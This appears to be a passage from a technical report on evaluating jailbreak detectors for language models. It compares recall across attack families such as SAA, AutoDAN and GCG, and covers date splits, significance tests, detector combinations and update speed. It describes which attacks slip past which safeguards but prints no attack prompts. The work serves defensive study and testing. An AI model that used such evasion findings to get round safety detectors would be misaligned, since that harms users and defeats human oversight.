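Tehabsim and colleagues also tested how much MTK's results depend on its reference prompts. They replaced 200 of its 800 harmful examples with SAA-style prompts, none of which appeared in the test, then refitted MTK and reset the threshold for 5% false alarms. The table gives averages over three sets of reference prompts. Its last column is calculated from the others and gives the change in average recall over all twelve families.

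| Language model | Recall on SAA, before → after | Recall on the other eleven, before → after | Change over all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 0.2% → 100% | 78.5% → 72.7% | +3.0 points |
| Vicuna | 1.1% → 100% | 56.3% → 49.2% | +1.7 points |
| Llama-2 | 4.0% → 70.6% | 61.0% → 56.4% | +1.3 points |
| Mistral | 43.8% → 32.4% | 47.2% → 9.5% | −35.5 points |

As a control, the researchers replaced the same 200 examples with ordinary harmful prompts. On Llama-3 this left recall on SAA at 0.2% and recall on the other families at 78.9%, so the SAA-style examples caused both the gain and the loss. On Llama-2 the control lowered recall on the other families by slightly more than the SAA-style examples did, so the loss there may be unrelated to SAA.

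The reference prompts can matter even when they are drawn at random. On Mistral, with the test prompts held fixed, MTK's recall on SAA ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the draw. A buyer comparing MTK with another detector on SAA could therefore get opposite results from two copies of MTK that differ only in their reference prompts.

Schaffer's conservation law does not predict the gain on one family and loss on the others on Llama-3, although the pattern resembles it. Under the law, gains and losses cancel only across every possible labelling, including labellings in which SAA prompts are harmless and ordinary questions are attacks. The experiment measures recall on twelve families under a single labelling. A detector could improve on all twelve or get worse on all twelve without violating the law, because the offsetting results can come from other labellings.

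So the law is neither confirmed by the trade-off on Llama-3 nor contradicted by the fall in both columns on Mistral. If the law applied across these twelve families, gains and losses would cancel, and the last column of the table would be zero. The size of the trade-off also varies. With another version of the SAA-style examples, MTK again caught all of SAA on Llama-3, but recall on the other eleven families fell by 2.3 points instead of 5.8. The losses probably come from MTK's design, since replacing a quarter of its harmful examples changes which neighbours it finds for every other prompt.

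## How should detectors be compared when new attacks are expected?

Developers should compare two detectors one attack family at a time, at the same false-alarm rate, and include families absent from both detectors' training data. The number of families matters more than the number of prompts. Often each detector will be better on some families. In that case, combining them, or choosing the one that is faster to update, may be more useful than deciding which is better overall.

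### What each step tests

| Step | Kind of novelty it tests |
|---|---|
| Set every threshold on recent benign traffic and check it on a separate sample | Unfamiliar benign prompts |
| Report recall for each attack family | Changes in how common known attacks are |
| Leave each family out of training in turn | A new method of attack |
| Train on prompts from before a date and test on later ones | Whatever changes actually happened after that date |
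| Write fresh prompts and keep them private | New requests and wording that no developer has trained on |
| Have people attack each detector | Responsive attackers |

The threshold should be set first because every recall figure depends on it. The benign sample used to set it should come from the service's own traffic, since a threshold set on curated prompts may not carry over to real users, as happened with MTK's.

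A buyer can instead test a detector on attacks first published after its developer finished training it. To compare two detectors this way, the buyer needs attacks published after both were trained. Publication dates are an imperfect safeguard. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a 2026 work on evaluating AI systems that write software, points out that a developer may have had private access to material before it became public, and that later models can train on a test once someone releases it. Keeping the test private avoids the second problem.

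Fresh prompts can also be harder than old ones for reasons unrelated to novelty, as some of Young's probably were. One remedy is to write each request both plainly and in a new disguise. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested LlamaGuard-8B this way on 100 harmful requests and three disguised versions of each. The detector blocked 72% of the plain requests and far fewer of the disguised ones. Because the requests were the same, the disguises must have caused the drop.

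### Splitting by date

Malware researchers have used date splits for years. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set three rules for testing detectors of malicious Android apps:

- Every training app must be older than every test app.
- The benign and malicious test apps must come from the same period.
- The share of malware in the test must be realistic.

TESSERACT tested malware detectors on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. The DREBIN detector had an F1 score of 0.91 in cross-validation, which mixes the years, but 0.58 when it was trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years.

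The detectors' ranking also changed with the evaluation method. A detector called MaMaDroid ranked first by the best scores in the original papers. In cross-validation on the new collection, DREBIN and a neural network scored about the same. When the training data predated the test data, the neural network averaged 0.64 over the 24 test months, DREBIN 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32. But DREBIN was ahead for the first few months, so a developer who retrains often might still prefer it.

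The second rule is easy to break when testing jailbreak detectors. A developer who tests on this year's attacks and benign conversations from 2023 may reward a detector for recognizing the year. When Pendlebury and colleagues took benign and malicious apps from different periods, DREBIN's score rose from 0.58 to 0.77.

These mistakes are common even among specialists. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that 73% used at least some information that would not be available in practice, such as future data in the training set.

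*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) split jailbreaks from February to December 2023 by date. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later. But the later attacks were probably less novel than one would expect from their dates. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks came from 76 templates, sampled each day according to their popularity on a website, so many later prompts must have combined an old template with a different request.

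The researchers also compared two detectors whose ranking reversed on new attack families. One was a language model retrained every week on its own predictions. The other, active monitoring, tests prompts that have already drawn a harmful reply. It replaces the request in the prompt with each of ten known harmful requests and flags the prompt if the replies contain at least five types of harm.

| Attacks | Retrained detector | Active monitoring |
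|---|---|---|
| Dated jailbreaks | 99.8% | 81.5% |
| AutoDAN (absent from the data) | 9% | 40% |
| GCG (absent from the data) | 12% | 59% |

There is good reason to hold out whole families of attacks from training, as well as splitting the data by date. A date split covers only the changes that occurred in its period, and those didn't include AutoDAN and GCG, two programs that generate jailbreaks automatically.

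### How much can twelve families show?

Suppose detector A has higher recall than detector B on 9 of 12 families. The sign test treats each family as a fair coin toss, as McNemar's test treats each disagreement, and calculates the probability of a split at least this uneven:

p = 2 × (220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 = 0.15

The numbers in brackets count the ways to win exactly 9, 10, 11 or 12 families, and the factor of 2 allows for B being the winner. With 10 wins, p is 0.04, so a single family determines whether the result is significant at the usual 5% level. With five families, even winning all five gives a p of 0.06.

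The test also misses many real differences. If A were better on 75% of all families, it would win on at least 10 of 12 only 39% of the time. A developer would need about 30 families to have an 80% chance of detecting that advantage.

More prompts per family don't help much. The standard error of A's average lead is

√( τ²/F + σ²/(F × n) )

where F is the number of families, n the number of prompts in each, τ the standard deviation of A's true lead across families, and σ the standard deviation of the result on a single prompt. In the running example of 1,000 attacks, σ is about 31 points. Suppose τ is 20 points, which is plausible given how much results varied between left-out datasets. With 12 families of 100 prompts, the standard error is 5.8 points. With 1,000 prompts per family it is still 5.8, but with 24 families of 100 prompts it falls to 4.1.

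The sign test assumes that the tested families resemble a random draw from future ones. Nobody can sample future attacks, and published families probably over-represent methods that are easy to automate. Related families weaken the evidence further. If detector A wins on 10 of 12 families but three of those wins are on variants of one template, counting the three as one is safer. A's record then becomes 8 of 10, and p rises from 0.04 to 0.11.

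The test also doesn't account for the size of each win. Detector A could win on ten attack families by 1 point each and lose on the other two by 60.

### When neither detector wins everywhere

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 detectors in eight fields, including finance, law and social media. It subdivided three of the fields, which gave 12 sets of results. Four detectors accounted for the highest F1 scores in all 12 sets.

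The same counting applies here, although these are fields rather than attack families. IBM's Granite Guardian 3B had a higher F1 score than WildGuard in 9 of the 12. Its three losses were all in social media, which Kang and colleagues had divided into messaging, communities and streaming. They found that a detector's results were usually consistent within a field. If each field counts once, Granite wins 7 of 8 and p falls from 0.15 to 0.07, so counting related results separately had made the evidence for Granite look weaker than it was.

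When no detector is best on every attack family, a developer can report a partial order, which ranks detector A above detector B only if A does at least as well on every family. Granite had higher recall than LlamaGuard 4 in all 12 sets, and a higher F1 score. It would therefore catch more attacks than LlamaGuard 4 whatever the mix of fields, provided the attacks within each field stayed similar.

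Granite and LlamaGuard 2 have no such order, because LlamaGuard 2 had higher recall on law, 86.6% against 74.3%. But this exception is probably due to the threshold. If half the prompts are unsafe, as the benchmark's balanced design suggests, then

F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + recall + false-alarm rate)

The calculated false-alarm rate on law is about 92% for LlamaGuard 2, which flagged almost everything, and 11% for Granite. A partial order of detectors is only meaningful if they all have the same false-alarm rate.

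Small samples can also produce an exception by chance. A reasonable rule is to count a family as a win only if the difference between the two detectors is significant under McNemar's test, with the significance level divided by the number of families. For pairs that remain unordered, the developer should list the families each detector wins, so buyers can weigh them by how often they expect each attack and how much harm it would do.

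### Which prompts to label

Labelling new traffic is expensive, but a developer who only wants to know which of two detectors is better can skip most of it. Suppose detectors A and B both score 100,000 unlabelled prompts without blocking any. They agree on 99,050, A alone flags 500, and B alone flags 450. People then label only the 950 prompts on which the detectors disagree.

| | Attacks | Benign prompts |
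|---|---|---|
| Only A flags | 120 | 380 |
| Only B flags | 60 | 390 |

A caught 60 more attacks than B and raised 10 fewer false alarms. Labels for the other 99,050 prompts could not change either difference, but the developer would need them to calculate recall, because this method doesn't count the attacks that both detectors missed. If 950 labels are too many, the developer can label a random sample from each disagreement set and scale up the counts.

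The labellers shouldn't know which detector flagged a prompt. They should also keep the borderline cases, because Arp and colleagues warn that removing items with uncertain labels from a test set biases the result. Grouping the 180 attacks by family shows whether A's advantage spans many families or comes from one popular template.

### One detector or several?

Combining detectors is worthwhile only if the extra attacks caught justify the added false alarms, computing and delay.

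Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested combinations drawn from 15 defences, most of them detectors. A combination blocked a prompt or reply if any of its detectors flagged it. WildGuard alone reduced the success of five representative attacks by 79.9% on average. Adding PromptGuard, a detector less than a fiftieth of WildGuard's size, raised the average reduction to 86.7% with no further loss of answer quality on ordinary requests.

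The researchers recommended three combinations. The last column of the table shows false alarms for two newer models on 250 benign prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| Combination | Reduction in attack success | Change in answer quality | Added parameters | Added delay | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five detectors and a modified prompt | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion | 2.16 s | 7.6%, 8.0% |
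| Four detectors | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion | 0.48 s | 8.0%, 7.2% |
| Two detectors | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion | none | 1.2%, 1.2% |

The pair of detectors lowers answer quality the most but raises the fewest false alarms on borderline prompts, so the choice of benign test can also reverse this ranking.

Luo and Han confirmed that the combinations also worked on the newer models and on a different collection of harmful requests. But they used the same five attack methods, so this wasn't a test on new attack families. They had chosen the attacks for their success against undefended models and didn't adapt any of them to the combinations. They also didn't set the combinations to a common false-alarm rate, so part of the gain may come from flagging more often.

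Piet and colleagues' results suggest that a held-out test can fail to show the value of combining detectors. On the dated jailbreaks, adding active monitoring to the retrained detector raised recall only from 99.8% to 99.9%, and false alarms from 1.0% to 1.1%. On GCG, the same combination would catch at least 59% of attacks, compared with 12% for the retrained detector alone.

A developer also has to decide how to combine the detectors' scores. In *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks*, Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida (2024) derived a rule for a defender who doesn't know which attack is coming and has no data for training. Each detector gives a probability that the input is an attack. The rule chooses the combined probability that minimizes the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, from any detector's probability.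 The combined probability is a weighted average of the detectors' probabilities, with weights recalculated for every input.

Suppose one detector gives a score of 99% and three others give 10%. A simple average is 32%, but this rule gives about 58%, so the one high score outweighs the three low ones. That helps if only one detector recognizes the attack, but it also lets one detector's confident false alarm outweigh the other three scores.

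The rule is optimal only if at least one detector is effective against each attack. For an entirely new attack, Granese and colleagues prove only that the error grows by at most a measure of the distance between old and new attacks. This bound is as loose here as the general bounds in domain adaptation. They tested the rule on altered images, using four small neural networks. It usually did better than the best existing detector, by up to 79.5 points of AUROC, but was slightly worse against some very small alterations. The gains may not be the same on prompts.

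### How fast can a detector be updated?

A detector that does badly on a new attack may still be the better choice if its developer can update it quickly. Suppose a new family of attacks brings 100 attempts a day for 60 days. Detector A catches 60% of them at first and takes 30 days to update, while Detector B catches 40% and takes 5 days. After its update, each catches 95%. Over the 60 days, A misses 1,350 attacks and B misses 575. But if a single successful attack could cause a catastrophe, recall on the first day matters more than the total.

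The ranking of detectors after an update can also depend on who labels the new data. Piet and colleagues compared three detectors with and without weekly retraining. The table gives each detector's recall at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Detector | No retraining | Retrained on its own labels | Retrained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, all weights trained | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3B, only a final layer trained | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |
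| TinyLlama | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |

The three detectors perform almost equally well with human labels, so a developer who can afford the labels might as well use the cheapest detector. Without human labels, the fully trained Llama performs clearly better than the other two.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports how many examples an update needs. Its detector, which had no initial training, went from catching 3.3% of attacks to 80% after about 90 adversarial prompts. This number is most useful alongside the false-alarm rate and recall on older attack families, since both can get worse during an update. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the malware study, found that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

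*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes updates to a detector in commercial use, which the security company Sangfor deployed on 30 March 2026 and whose traffic it monitored until June. From the threats that got past the detector, the researchers chose three new jailbreak techniques and three kinds of harmful content that it hadn't covered, then trained six successive versions, one for each threat. This is a natural test of updating because it follows the order of events in a real service. But these threats would be an unfair test of the original detector against a competitor, as would any collection of attacks that got past a deployed detector.

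### What developers report

AI developers already take some of these steps. Anthropic set thresholds on real conversations and had people attack its classifiers, and Google DeepMind tested its probes only on unfamiliar data. But the two companies used different prompts and thresholds, so a buyer can't use these results to rank their detectors against each other.

Buyers who run their own tests face other obstacles. Kang and colleagues note that some commercial services, including Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail, don't provide a score with each verdict. Without scores, a buyer can't adjust the threshold to match another detector's false-alarm rate. Luo and Han add that providers may apply stricter filters to accounts that repeatedly break their rules, so a tester who submits thousands of attacks may get different results from one run to the next.
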